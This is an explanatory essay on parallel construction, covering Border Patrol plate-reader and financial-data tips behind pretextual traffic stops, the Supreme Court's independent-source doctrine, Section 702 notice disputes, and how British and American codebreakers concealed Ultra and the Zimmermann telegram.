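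In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer through Kingsville, Texas, towards the border. He worked for a small firm that carried furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico, and he had packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina. A local officer, Richard Beltran, stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop and told police the truck might contain contraband.

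The police used plate reader data to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route. He consented to a search, and Border Patrol agents arrived to help. They found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Beltran arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime. His supervisor said the money came from customers, who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the vehicle. The firm's owner estimated he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

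Police and court records in this case mentioned the Border Patrol's request, so the reporters could reconstruct it. In other cases they found only vague references to a tip from an unnamed agency. Former officials said the Border Patrol tried to keep the plate readers out of police reports and court documents, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them. In Texas, agents and sheriff's deputies exchanged tips in a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, where one participant turned on disappearing messages. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governed its use of plate readers but would not discuss specific operations, citing national security.

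Insiders disagree about how well the predictions worked. One former agent who worked on pattern detection in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Both men could be right if the agent also relied on other information, such as informants' tips or drivers' criminal records. The agent may also have remembered his successes better than his failures.

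Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 on a border highway carries contraband. For 85 percent of the vehicles flagged by travel pattern alone to be carrying it, the pattern would have to be about 5,700 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. A quick trip to the border and back cannot be nearly that distinctive, since people also make such trips for work and to see relatives.

A hit rate of 10 percent is easier to believe. The pattern would still have to be about 110 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. Using it would be far better than stopping cars at random, but police would search nine innocent drivers for every smuggler they caught. After Babb found nothing in the car of Alek Schott, a Houston man who later sued, he said, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens." He may have had a similar figure in mind, and Schott's lawyers took him to mean that most of his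 department's searches find nothing suspicious.

### Bank records as a reason for a stop

The Associated Press report alarmed some members of Congress. Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details about the plate readers and their use, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). But the network seems to have kept growing. In March 2026, people in Southern California noticed new plate readers that appeared to be the Border Patrol's, according to The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026).

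In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that the Border Patrol was also using drivers' finances to choose whom to stop. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* describes units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. The police then stop people whom nobody suspects of any specific crime.

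The best-documented case is the May 2026 traffic stop of Kyle Olson in Montana. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst, Matthew Phelps, checked "law enforcement-sensitive databases" and saw financial patterns that he considered typical of the drug trade. He also reviewed Olson's criminal history, then sent the information to a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson and gave an obstructed number plate as the reason. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. The authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

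Olson learned about the financial analysis from a document by Phelps that he received during discovery, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026). The disclosure rules worked in his case, but only because he faced charges. If the officers had found nothing and let him go, he would probably still think they had stopped him because of his number plate.

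What Phelps wrote does not establish Techdirt's conclusion that the government is collecting bank records in bulk and feeding them to an algorithm, though that conclusion may be true. American banks have long had to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and an analyst who had seen only those reports could have written the same thing. CBP would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. In *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published in October 2026, the privacy group EPIC objects that the agency also refuses to explain how it acquired the records.

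An older DEA program suggests how many innocent people this kind of data can bring under suspicion. From 2008 to 2013, the DEA collected the names of people who bought a certain product from major sellers, because it believed traffickers often used the product. DOJ OIG reported that the agency had recorded only 131 arrests from tens of thousands of purchases, and some of those arrests came from a separate operation. The true number could be higher because DEA offices reported their results inconsistently, but the great majority of buyers had no known connection to drugs.

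404 Media found targeting teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and CBP would not say whether there were others. In late November 2026, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* listed no court order restricting the program. It listed an October American Civil Liberties Union article reporting that police agencies were increasingly using AI tools to pick out drivers by their travel patterns, and that the minor infractions police cited might be pretexts.

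### How common parallel construction is

Human Rights Watch's study, which drew on 95 criminal cases and 24 interviews, is good evidence of how parallel construction works. Former officials described the practice firsthand, and the researchers could compare their accounts with court records and government papers. But the 95 cases were not a random sample of prosecutions, so they can't show what share of all cases involve a hidden source. A search for signs of concealment will miss cases in which agents hid the source well, and it may also include some in which an odd traffic stop involved no hidden source.

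The insiders' estimates, Litt's small minority of criminal cases and Rizer's "daily affair," are too vague to show how common the practice was. Federal courts sentence roughly 20,000 people a year for drug offences. If the unit's tips led to one conviction every working day, that would be about 250 a year, or a little over 1 percent of the total. Ten a day would be more than 12 percent, and Rizer's phrase fits either figure. The two men may also have been counting different things, because a prosecutor can use a tip without hiding it from the court.

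Nobody has a reliable count of how often this happens, largely because successful concealment leaves no trace in the records that an outsider would search. The court file describes only the second route, and no court file exists for drivers whom the police search and release. Tau and Burke could not establish how many people the Border Patrol's program had affected.

The agencies could produce at least a partial count of how often agents obtained the same records a second time. Each DEA subpoena for a Hemisphere report carries a case file number, so an auditor could look up those cases and check whether agents had obtained the records again and whether prosecutors knew about the first set. DOJ OIG recommended regular audits of the DEA's use of Hemisphere, but their purpose was to check that the agency was following its own policies and the laws on obtaining phone records.

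## When the law treats a second route as independent

Police sometimes find evidence illegally and then find it again by lawful means. American judges decide whether the second finding is usable mainly by asking whether the police would have made it without what they learned illegally. If so, the prosecution can normally use the evidence; otherwise, the exclusionary rule normally keeps it out. The Supreme Court developed this test between 1920 and 1988, in cases where the defence already knew about the illegal first step.

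### How the Supreme Court built the test

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father, then went to the family company's office without a warrant and took all the papers they could find. The government returned the papers on a judge's order but kept copies, and prosecutors used what they had learned to subpoena the originals. The Supreme Court rejected this second route to the same papers because the government was still using knowledge it had gained from the raid. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes added that the facts in the papers had not become "sacred and inaccessible," and that the government could prove them like any others if it learned them from an independent source.

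In *Nardone v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court excluded both illegally wiretapped calls and the evidence agents had found by following them up, which Justice Felix Frankfurter called "fruit of the poisonous tree." Under his opinion, a defendant must first show that the government tapped phones illegally, which is impossible for a defendant who doesn't know about the wiretap. The defendant then gets a chance to show that a substantial part of the case came from the taps, and the government can answer by proving that its evidence had an independent origin.

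In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), narcotics agents in San Francisco broke into James Toy's home behind his laundry and arrested him without good grounds. Toy told them about a man named Johnny Yee, who handed over heroin and said he had got it from Toy and Wong Sun. The Court barred the prosecution from using Toy's words or Yee's heroin against Toy. But it allowed a statement by Wong Sun, whom the agents had also arrested illegally, because he had gone home after his release and returned voluntarily several days later to make it. The Court explained that to exclude evidence, a defendant has to show that the police exploited their illegal act, not merely that they would never have found the evidence without it.

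*Nix v. Williams* (1984) concerned a second route that nobody completed. An Iowa detective got a murder suspect to talk, in violation of his right to a lawyer, and the suspect led the police to a child's body. Volunteers were already searching the area, but the police called off the search when the suspect began to help. The Court admitted the evidence about the body because the searchers would have found the body anyway. Under this rule, called inevitable discovery, the prosecution must show that a lawful discovery was more likely than not.

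The case closest to parallel construction is *Murray v. United States* (1988). In April 1983 federal agents forced their way into a South Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw burlap-wrapped bales. They left the bales alone, kept watch on the building and asked a magistrate for a search warrant without mentioning that they had already been inside. About eight hours after the break-in they had their warrant, went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana. By four votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution could use the bales if the search under the warrant was a "genuinely independent source." A judge has to ask two questions:

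- Did what the agents saw during the illegal entry prompt their decision to seek the warrant?
- Did the agents present information from that entry to the magistrate, and did it affect his decision to issue the warrant?

If the answer to either question is yes, the warrant was not independent. The agents' silence helped them on the second question, because the magistrate could not have relied on something he was never told. The trial judge had not clearly found, on the first question, that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not looked inside, so the Court sent the case back.

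Murray's lawyers warned that police would routinely break in to check whether a warrant was worth the trouble. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, thought police would be foolish to do this. An officer who had grounds for a warrant would also have to convince a trial judge that the break-in hadn't influenced the decision to seek the warrant or the decision to grant it. An officer without grounds would gain nothing, because he couldn't use what he saw to get a warrant.

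Scalia's reasoning holds only if the trial judge hears about the break-in. Suppose judges hear about one secret entry in fifty. The officer then risks losing one good case in fifty, but he never wastes a day getting a warrant for an empty warehouse. If he doesn't yet have grounds for a warrant, the entry shows him which buildings to watch until he does.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, wanted the police to point to something a judge could check, such as a warrant application they had begun before entering. Scalia replied that judges need not believe assurances from officers that the facts make implausible. Marshall's rule would be harder on honest officers, but it looks better suited to cases where the police control nearly all the evidence about their own motives.

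The attenuation exception, which the Court applied to Wong Sun's statement, covers evidence that traces back to an illegal act only through a weak or broken connection. Since *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), judges have considered how much time passed, whether something else intervened, and how deliberate or serious the misconduct was. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man without adequate grounds, ran his name and learned of an old arrest warrant for a traffic offence. The officer arrested him and found methamphetamine on him. The Court allowed the drugs as evidence because the warrant predated the stop and was unrelated to it.

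### Three versions of the van

The case of Burney's van full of heroin on Interstate 95 can involve a dispute about disclosure, a dispute about exclusion, or no good objection, depending on where the tip came from and what the police did with it.

Suppose the tip came from a wiretap that a judge had approved. The police have done nothing illegal, so there is no reason to exclude the heroin. The driver may still want to hear the calls, in case they help clear him or show that an informant talked him into the trip. That dispute is about disclosure, and a judge can settle it by reading the transcripts in private.

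Now suppose the police tapped the driver's own phone illegally, and the unmarked cars followed him only because of what they heard. Murray's case concerned a warrant, but a judge can easily apply the same test to a traffic stop by asking whether the illegal wiretap prompted the police to follow the van. It did, so the stop was not an independent source, and the dispute is over whether to exclude the heroin. The prosecution could say that the driver's lane change was a new event that broke the connection, like the arrest warrant in *Strieff*. That argument seems weak because the officer in *Strieff* came across the warrant by luck, whereas the police followed the van to catch the driver in a violation.

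Finally, suppose the police made the same illegal recording but nobody acted on it. A state trooper who has never heard of the driver stops him for speeding, becomes suspicious and has a dog sniff the van. The heroin he finds has an independent source, so the driver can't have it excluded, however outrageous the wiretap was.

An officer could write the same report in all three cases, beginning with a minor traffic violation. A judge who reads it won't learn that there was a tip, or whether anyone broke the law to get it. If the officer wasn't told where the tip came from, he may not know whether it was obtained legally either.

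Even full disclosure would not always help the driver. Under the Fourth Amendment, people can object only to violations of their own rights. In *Wong Sun*, the prosecution could not use Yee's heroin against Toy, whose home the agents had invaded, but could use it against Wong Sun. If the police had illegally tapped the phone of a smuggler in Florida who never called the driver, the driver would probably lose for the same reason.

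### What a traffic violation settles

Prosecutors who defend a whisper stop can cite *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes drug officers in Washington, D.C., saw a truck wait unusually long at a stop sign, then turn without signalling and speed off. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in Michael Whren's hands. Whren argued that the traffic violation was only an excuse. The Court held unanimously that the officers' real motive did not matter under the Fourth Amendment as long as they had probable cause to believe the driver had broken a traffic law.

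This can be reconciled with *Murray*, in which the Court told judges to ask what had prompted the agents' decision, because the two defendants raised different issues. Whren disputed whether the stop itself was lawful, while Murray disputed whether an earlier illegal act had tainted an otherwise lawful search. Human Rights Watch points out that the Court in *Whren* did not consider illegal investigative work that had led to the stop. A prosecutor who cites *Whren* in the case of the illegally tapped driver has shown that the stop was lawful, but not that the heroin is admissible.

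A traffic violation also gives the officer little time. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court held that police may not prolong a traffic stop for a dog sniff unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. An officer with a dog in his car can walk it around the van while a colleague writes the ticket. If the nearest dog is half an hour away, the officer needs reasonable suspicion to keep the driver waiting, and his best basis for it may be the tip he isn't supposed to mention.

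The police could solve this problem by disclosing the tip. Under the collective-knowledge rule, an officer can act on another officer's request if the requesting officer had sufficient grounds. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), Kentucky police stopped a man because police in an Ohio town had circulated a flyer about him after a robbery. The Kentucky officers didn't know the evidence against him, but the Supreme Court upheld the stop because the Ohio police had enough evidence to justify a brief one.

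Under that rule, a lawful wiretap could justify stopping the van even if the driver never broke a traffic law. The prosecution would then have to show a judge what the wiretap had revealed, which it doesn't have to do if the officer relies on a lane change instead.

### Hiding an informant's name and hiding a tip

Government lawyers also look to old cases about informants. Robert Litt, the former intelligence lawyer, mentioned *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) to Human Rights Watch, and the DEA cites *Scher* (1938) in its training materials. The facts of *Scher* closely resemble those of the van case. Officers had a confidential tip that a car with particular plates would be carrying illegal whiskey at a particular time, and they followed it and found the bottles. But they told the court about the tip, so the defence knew that somebody had informed on Scher and failed only to get the informant's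 name.

In *Roviaro*, too, everyone knew there was an informant. He had taken part in the heroin deal while a police officer hid in the boot of his car. The Court said that judges should weigh the public's interest in protecting informants against the defendant's need to prepare a defence. It reversed Roviaro's conviction because the informant was the only other participant in the deal and might have helped the defence. These cases support asking a judge to keep a source's identity secret, but they offer little support for hiding the source's existence from the judge.

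### Whether prosecutors have to ask

Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must learn of evidence favourable to the defendant that is known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case. Several prosecutors have argued that this duty does not extend to intelligence agencies. In *United States v. Simmons*, a 2014 New York homicide and drug case that Human Rights Watch examined, prosecutors wrote that the NSA "is not part of the prosecution team." In *United States v. Khan*, Oregon prosecutors used a similar argument to oppose an order requiring other agencies to preserve their records.

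Some limit is practical, because the American government has millions of employees and a prosecutor in a robbery case cannot ask all of them what they know. But Jessica Carmichael, a Virginia defence lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that an intelligence agency joins the prosecution team when it provides evidence in a specific case. That is a sensible limit, though a prosecutor who doesn't know about an agency's tip won't know that the agency has joined the team.

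The government's position is also hard to reconcile with the collective-knowledge rule. Prosecutors can justify a stop by combining what several agencies knew, yet they treat the agencies as separate when resisting disclosure. Andrew Dalack, a defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania terrorism case, made a related complaint to the judge that the government wanted no wall between intelligence and police work at the start of an investigation but wanted the wall back when the defendant asked for evidence.

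Prosecutors can also answer that the defendant is guessing. The defence lawyer for Syed Ali, a Texas smoke shop owner accused of selling synthetic marijuana, noted that the government had handed over a large amount of material, but none of it explained how the investigation began. The FBI had included Ali in a terrorism investigation, although he never faced a terrorism charge. The prosecutors called the defence's request a "speculative fishing expedition" and did not say whether there had been intelligence surveillance.

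Litt thought a defendant should have to make an "affirmative showing" that such surveillance may have taken place. He suspected that some lawyers were using criminal cases to attack surveillance programs they could not otherwise challenge, when the purpose of a trial is to decide whether the defendant is guilty. That worry is reasonable, but agencies keep secret most of the facts a defendant would need to make such a showing.

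Carmichael suggested that judges could instead look for odd features in a case's origins and have prosecutors make inquiries one step at a time. Judge Liam O'Grady did something like this in *United States v. Collins*, a case about cyberattacks by the activist network Anonymous. He wanted to know why the prosecutors could not ask the NSA whether anyone had been undercover in certain online chats. "You're acting like this is climbing Mount Everest," he said. The prosecutors agreed to ask. Most of the defendants soon made plea bargains, so the case offers little guidance on what a court should do with the answer.

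### The prosecutor's answer in *Lara*

In *United States v. Lara*, Judge Elizabeth Laporte and the prosecutor S. Waqar Hasib discussed parallel construction after the defence asked for the DEA's administrative subpoenas. According to the transcript quoted by Human Rights Watch, the defence suspected that agents had used the subpoenas to get more phone data than the government admitted, or to hide other surveillance. Hasib refused to hand them over, saying, "We have to draw the line somewhere."

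Laporte let him keep the subpoenas because nothing so far showed that the government had hidden the source of its evidence, but she added, "I have to say that I wonder." She said she was very disturbed by reports that agents obtained information one way, replicated it and did not tell the court, which she thought was wrong.

She gave the example of a lawful search guided by an illegal one, and said the evidence might be fruit of the poisonous tree. Hasib replied that the example fell under the independent source doctrine, which was well established.

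Hasib was right that the doctrine is well established, but he misapplied it to the facts Laporte had described. Under *Murray*, a lawful search is not independent if the police carried it out only because of what they had learned illegally. Agents who re-create an earlier finding will usually be in this position, since they would not know what to look for without it. If the first technique was lawful, there is no taint to remove.

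Hasib may not have been speaking for the whole government, but his answer resembles a theory that senior officials have applied to surveillance. In July 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, indicated to a House committee that government lawyers use exclusionary-rule analysis to decide whether evidence derives from Section 702 surveillance. That analysis includes the exceptions for independent sources, inevitable discovery and attenuation. If the lawyers conclude that evidence has an independent source, the defendant gets no notice, and no judge checks their conclusion. If the surveillance were disclosed, the lawyers would have to persuade a judge while the defence argued against them.

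### The argument among scholars

Melanie Reid, a law professor, gave the fullest defence of the DEA in her law review article *NSA and DEA Intelligence Sharing* (2015), arguing that the practice is legal and that Reuters and the television drama *The Good Wife* "got it wrong." The case for legality is strong when the original source was lawful. Police may act on tips, they need not present every tip at trial, and defendants have no general right to a history of the investigation. Litt told Human Rights Watch that, apart from arguments such as entrapment, a defendant has no right to challenge government activity that did not lead to the evidence.

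Babazadeh and Human Rights Watch object mainly to who decides whether a second route is independent. Human Rights Watch accepts that some courts might agree with the government's theories in individual cases, but complains that the government "secretly places itself in the judge's role." Both also worry that agents who expect their methods to stay hidden will have less reason to obey the law in future searches. These objections are strongest when the practice starts with warrantless surveillance, as it does in Carmichael's description in *Parallel Construction*, a guide for defence lawyers.

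Much of this disagreement comes from the examples each side has in mind. Defenders picture police protecting a source, such as a lawful wiretap on a cartel, while critics picture police hiding an illegal search to escape the exclusionary rule. Both can be right about their own example, but the defenders' position depends on government lawyers sorting the cases correctly with nobody checking. The DEA's delay in assessing whether it could legally use the Hemisphere call records gives some reason to doubt that they will.

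### Evidence laundering between officers

Police can sometimes benefit from an illegal search without hiding it. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator asked a clerk in a neighbouring county whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring's arrest, and she said yes. The investigator arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within minutes, the clerk called back to say that her computer was wrong and a court had withdrawn the warrant months earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four. It reasoned that excluding evidence is worthwhile only when it deters deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances recurring negligence. The clerk's department, in the Court's view, had made an isolated mistake.

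In *Evidence Laundering in a Post-Herring World* (2016), Kay Levine, Jenia Turner and Ronald Wright use "evidence laundering" to describe cases where one officer makes a constitutional mistake in gathering evidence and passes the results to a second officer, who develops them further and hands them to prosecutors. Courts that look only at the second officer see someone who acted in good faith. The paper argues that this narrow focus rewards police for spreading responsibility and knowing little about each other's work, and that judges should look at the whole chain of officers.

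The argument matters for secret tips because it gives the government a second line of defence if a defendant discovers an illegal wiretap. Prosecutors can say that the officer who stopped the van knew nothing of the wiretap and honestly saw a traffic violation. Under *Herring*, that defence should fail if the agency that made the recording knew it was breaking the law. But if officials believed in good faith that the surveillance was legal, or broke a rule through carelessness, the driver could prove that the wiretap was illegal and led to the stop, and still fail to exclude the heroin.

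### A guilty plea made without notice

Congress requires the government to notify a person whose communications it collected under Section 702 if it intends to use evidence obtained or derived from that surveillance against them in court. Prosecutors gave no such notices until October 2013. In a few earlier cases, defence lawyers suspected the surveillance only because of a politician's public remark.

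Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen living in Brooklyn, had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was serving a 15-year sentence when prosecutors told him in February 2014 that some of their evidence had come from surveillance under Section 702. Before his plea, they had told him only about surveillance under individual court orders. Judge John Gleeson let him withdraw the plea because Hasbajrami had not known enough about the case against him to make an informed decision. Gleeson later refused to exclude the evidence, and Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again while keeping the right to appeal.

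His appeal led to the most important rulings so far on how the FBI searches these communications. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the collection itself, but said that searching the stored messages for someone in the United States may be a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. It sent the case back for a judge to find out what the FBI had done. In December 2024 a district judge ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches in the case, but she let the prosecution use the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules in force at the time. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves the program, has rejected the argument that such searches need a warrant.

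So Hasbajrami won the legal argument, but it did not help him at that stage. Without the late notice, no judge would have considered the question in his case, and he would have kept serving a sentence for a plea he made while mistaken about how the government had found him.

### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day after the House failed to pass a short extension, as reported in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The surveillance continued because, under the law's transition rules, orders already in effect remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The secret court had approved another year of the program on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. The same rules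 keep the old law in force for those orders, so defendants presumably still have a right to notice.

The judges had found problems with the program in the opinion they issued that day. In a June letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2026), a Democrat who has long campaigned for limits on surveillance, wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had called for its release by 15 May, but the administration refused.

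The government's 180-day period for reviewing such opinions ended on 13 September, and in October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of illegally keeping this one secret. According to a WIRED report summarised in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), the court had objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires.

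Missing records would be a particular problem for notice. Suppose an analyst finds an American's emails with one of these filters and passes a tip to the FBI, which opens an investigation and later gets a warrant. Even a prosecutor who checks whether Section 702 played a part may find nothing, because the analyst never recorded the search. The search could also be missing from the official figures. According to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, but such a count depends on agencies recording their searches.

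In November senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of both houses in January. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, warned that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" in early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed a quick renewal without major reforms. They told Sledge that a warrant requirement was one of their long-standing goals (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

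On 24 November EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to obtain the March opinion. As of early December, Congress had still not restored the law. If it does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the current approval runs out. Messages the agencies have already collected could still lead them to a suspect after that.

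## How wartime codebreakers hid the source of what they knew

During the two world wars, British and American codebreakers who built second routes to what they already knew had to allay an enemy's suspicions rather than satisfy a court's rules. A defendant who suspects a hidden wiretap can ask a judge to make the prosecutors answer, but a government that suspects an enemy of reading its messages cannot compel documents or testimony. The enemy may also lie, so the government has to infer the truth from what it can see, chiefly its own losses.

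### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent a coded message intended for the president of Mexico, proposing that Mexico join the German side and reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the First World War against Germany. Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the war, so the Germans depended on other countries' lines, including those of the still-neutral United States. A translated German report in *The Zimmermann Telegram*, a history from the NSA's in-house journal, traces the message's route. The Foreign Office in Berlin gave the coded text to the American ambassador and told him it dealt with the Allies' reply to President Wilson. He cabled it to Washington via Copenhagen, and the State Department delivered it to the German embassy.

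The British were secretly tapping that cable. GG Archives' *Prelude to War* says that Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office, intercepted the message on 17 January. It also describes a second copy sent over Swedish lines, but the German report mentions only the American route for this message.

The Zimmermann telegram could help bring the United States into the war, but publishing it might reveal to the Germans that Room 40 had broken their codes, and to the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic traffic. William Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, feared that the State Department would then change its own codes, according to a 2012 Washington Times review of Thomas Boghardt's archival study. Room 40's text also had gaps, which might have made the Americans doubt it.

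Hall found a second copy of the message, which the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City by commercial telegraph. The legation there did not hold the new code, 0075, so the embassy had used an older one, 13040. British agents bribed a telegraph employee in Mexico for a copy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office. Room 40 had recovered most of the older code and could now fill the gaps. The copy carried a new heading and the date of the Washington relay, 19 January, so anyone who compared it with the German files would suspect a leak between Washington and Mexico.

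The Americans then created a further source of their own for the telegram. Walter Page, their ambassador in London, cabled the text to Wilson on 24 February. In the cable, which DocsTeach reproduces, he said Washington could probably get the coded version from the local telegraph office and explained how to recognise it. Officials retrieved it from Western Union and sent it to London, where a member of Page's staff deciphered it with keys from Room 40. Wilson could now truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram. When the Associated Press published it on 1 March, the government vouched for it but refused to explain further, saying that lives were at risk. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the two governments also used a story that a British agent had stolen an uncoded copy in Mexico.

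Using the Mexican copy hid from the American government that Britain had tapped the cable, and from the Germans that Britain had broken their newer code. The Western Union copy hid Britain's part from the American public, many of whom would have suspected a British forgery. The talk of endangered lives discouraged questions in the Senate and suggested to Berlin that it had a traitor. Page and Wilson helped hide Room 40's work without knowing that it included reading their own cables.

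### What the investigators in Berlin concluded

The German investigators reported on 4 April 1917. They considered whether the Americans had the newer code or the older one, or had got the text from a traitor.

They had good reasons to think that the Americans could not read the newer code. Americans who could read the message would hardly have forwarded it, and a companion telegram in the same code had announced a submarine campaign that later took Washington by surprise. They also doubted that anyone had decoded the version in the older code. The published text was complete, down to "Arizona," which took four code groups, and an outsider piecing the code together from old messages would surely have missed something. They thought someone with the whole codebook would have published the serial number and the ambassador's signature to prove that the telegram was genuine.

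The investigators found that the embassy in Washington kept its codes in a worn cabinet whose combination nobody had changed since 1902, but they thought treason more likely. Twelve officials had access to the filing cabinet that held the deciphered telegram, and nearly all had been alone in the office at some point while it was there. The American statement about endangered lives seemed to support this theory. The investigators had no evidence against any particular official, and the suspects' superiors vouched for all of them.

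Much of this reasoning was sound, and the Americans really could not read the newer code. The investigators went wrong by focusing on the government that had published the telegram. They mentioned that the British might have supplied material on the older code but thought it unlikely that anyone could have read the message that way. Hall's second route helped mislead them. It gave him a version in a code that Room 40 could read almost completely, and the investigators took the completeness as a sign of theft. Zimmermann had meanwhile admitted writing the telegram, and the United States declared war that week.

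### The rules for using Ultra

In the Second World War the Allies had to hide a continuous supply of Ultra, their name for intelligence from the enemy's more important ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In his Cambridge talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) put the output from German machine ciphers at up to 90,000 messages a month.

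The regulations of March 1944 for Europe, North Africa and the Middle East survive in USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar study for the board that oversaw American communications intelligence. Commanders had to camouflage any action based on Ultra so that the enemy could not trace it to Ultra alone. They could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, only after suitable reconnaissance. "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Orders to units outside the secret could never name a ship that Ultra had revealed or give the precise time or place of an enemy operation. Officers briefing pilots had to stick to essential details that could have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance.

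The regulations also limited who could receive Ultra. In the field, it normally went no lower than an army headquarters, where the commander, his chief of staff and a few senior intelligence and operations officers received it. They signed a form acknowledging the penalties for disclosure and could not take the messages out of the building. Small teams called Special Liaison Units delivered the messages in special ciphers and, at the lower headquarters, took them back and destroyed them. Officers who knew a lot about Ultra were not supposed to move to posts where the enemy might capture them.

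Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wanted even fewer people to see some messages about the Western Desert. Finest Hour (2010), a journal about Churchill, quotes him asking why anyone but the three commanders-in-chief needed to know: "They can give orders without giving reasons." His own private office did not know what was in the locked boxes of decrypts he received.

### Aircraft sent to be seen

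The best-known use of the reconnaissance rule was against the ships that supplied the German and Italian armies in North Africa. The British learned from decrypts when the ships would sail and by what route. Hinsley said that before attacking a ship, commanders put an aircraft or submarine where it would sight the ship, without telling the crew why they were there. The crew then radioed a report, which the Germans and Italians intercepted.

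Hinsley said the British sank 40 to 60 percent of the ships at two or three stages of the war, and that the enemy explained the losses by assuming Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a large reconnaissance force on Malta. Britain actually had 25 submarines and three aircraft. He gave these figures in answer to a question, and the 400 sounds as if it grew in the retelling. The crew really did see the ship, just as the officer in a whisper stop really does see the lane change, but neither may know why they were sent there.

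In the Atlantic, the British at first used decrypts mainly to steer convoys away from German U-boats. That was harder to explain than finding a ship, because an aircrew could pretend to discover a ship but not an empty patch of sea. The Germans could see that they were finding fewer convoys even though they had more U-boats on patrol. To spread the idea that they had a miraculous radar, the British told pilots to repeat it to German interrogators if captured, and let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp.

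The US Navy gave its ships' commanders estimates of U-boat positions that supposedly came from direction finding, which locates a radio by taking bearings on its signal. According to USCIB, much of the Navy itself believed that excellent direction finding had won the Atlantic campaign.

The British also hid their source from the Soviet Union. A week after Germany invaded it in 1941, they began sending Moscow summaries of decrypts, but attributed the information to senior German officers who were passing it through Switzerland. They did this partly because they knew the Germans were reading Russian ciphers. Hinsley said the British later learned that a Soviet agent at Bletchley had been passing actual decrypts to Moscow for part of the war.

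### Guesses that were unusually good

Ultra often reached troops as the opinion of an analyst who seemed good at guessing. The USCIB study gives an American example from the Ninth Air Force in 1944–45, where an intelligence staff worked from "Y," the interception of lower-level radio traffic. Y showed that ordinary fighters were in the air behind the front whenever German jets were flying, but it did not show why. Ultra showed that the fighters were protecting the jets as they took off and landed. The Y staff could then publish that explanation as a "guess."

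All the evidence in such a report was real, and any colleague could check it. The analysts used Ultra to choose among several reasonable interpretations of it. The officer who handled Ultra there called it "the guide and censor" for Y, and wrote that without Ultra the staff would have stated many of their opinions less confidently or not at all.

When Ultra revealed that a particular German division was on its way to the front, officers in Italy might hide the source by writing that recent German casualties made reinforcement likely and listing five divisions that could come, including the right one. They dropped the other four as ordinary reports confirmed the move. Any air photographs or prisoner's statement they cited instead had to be genuine.

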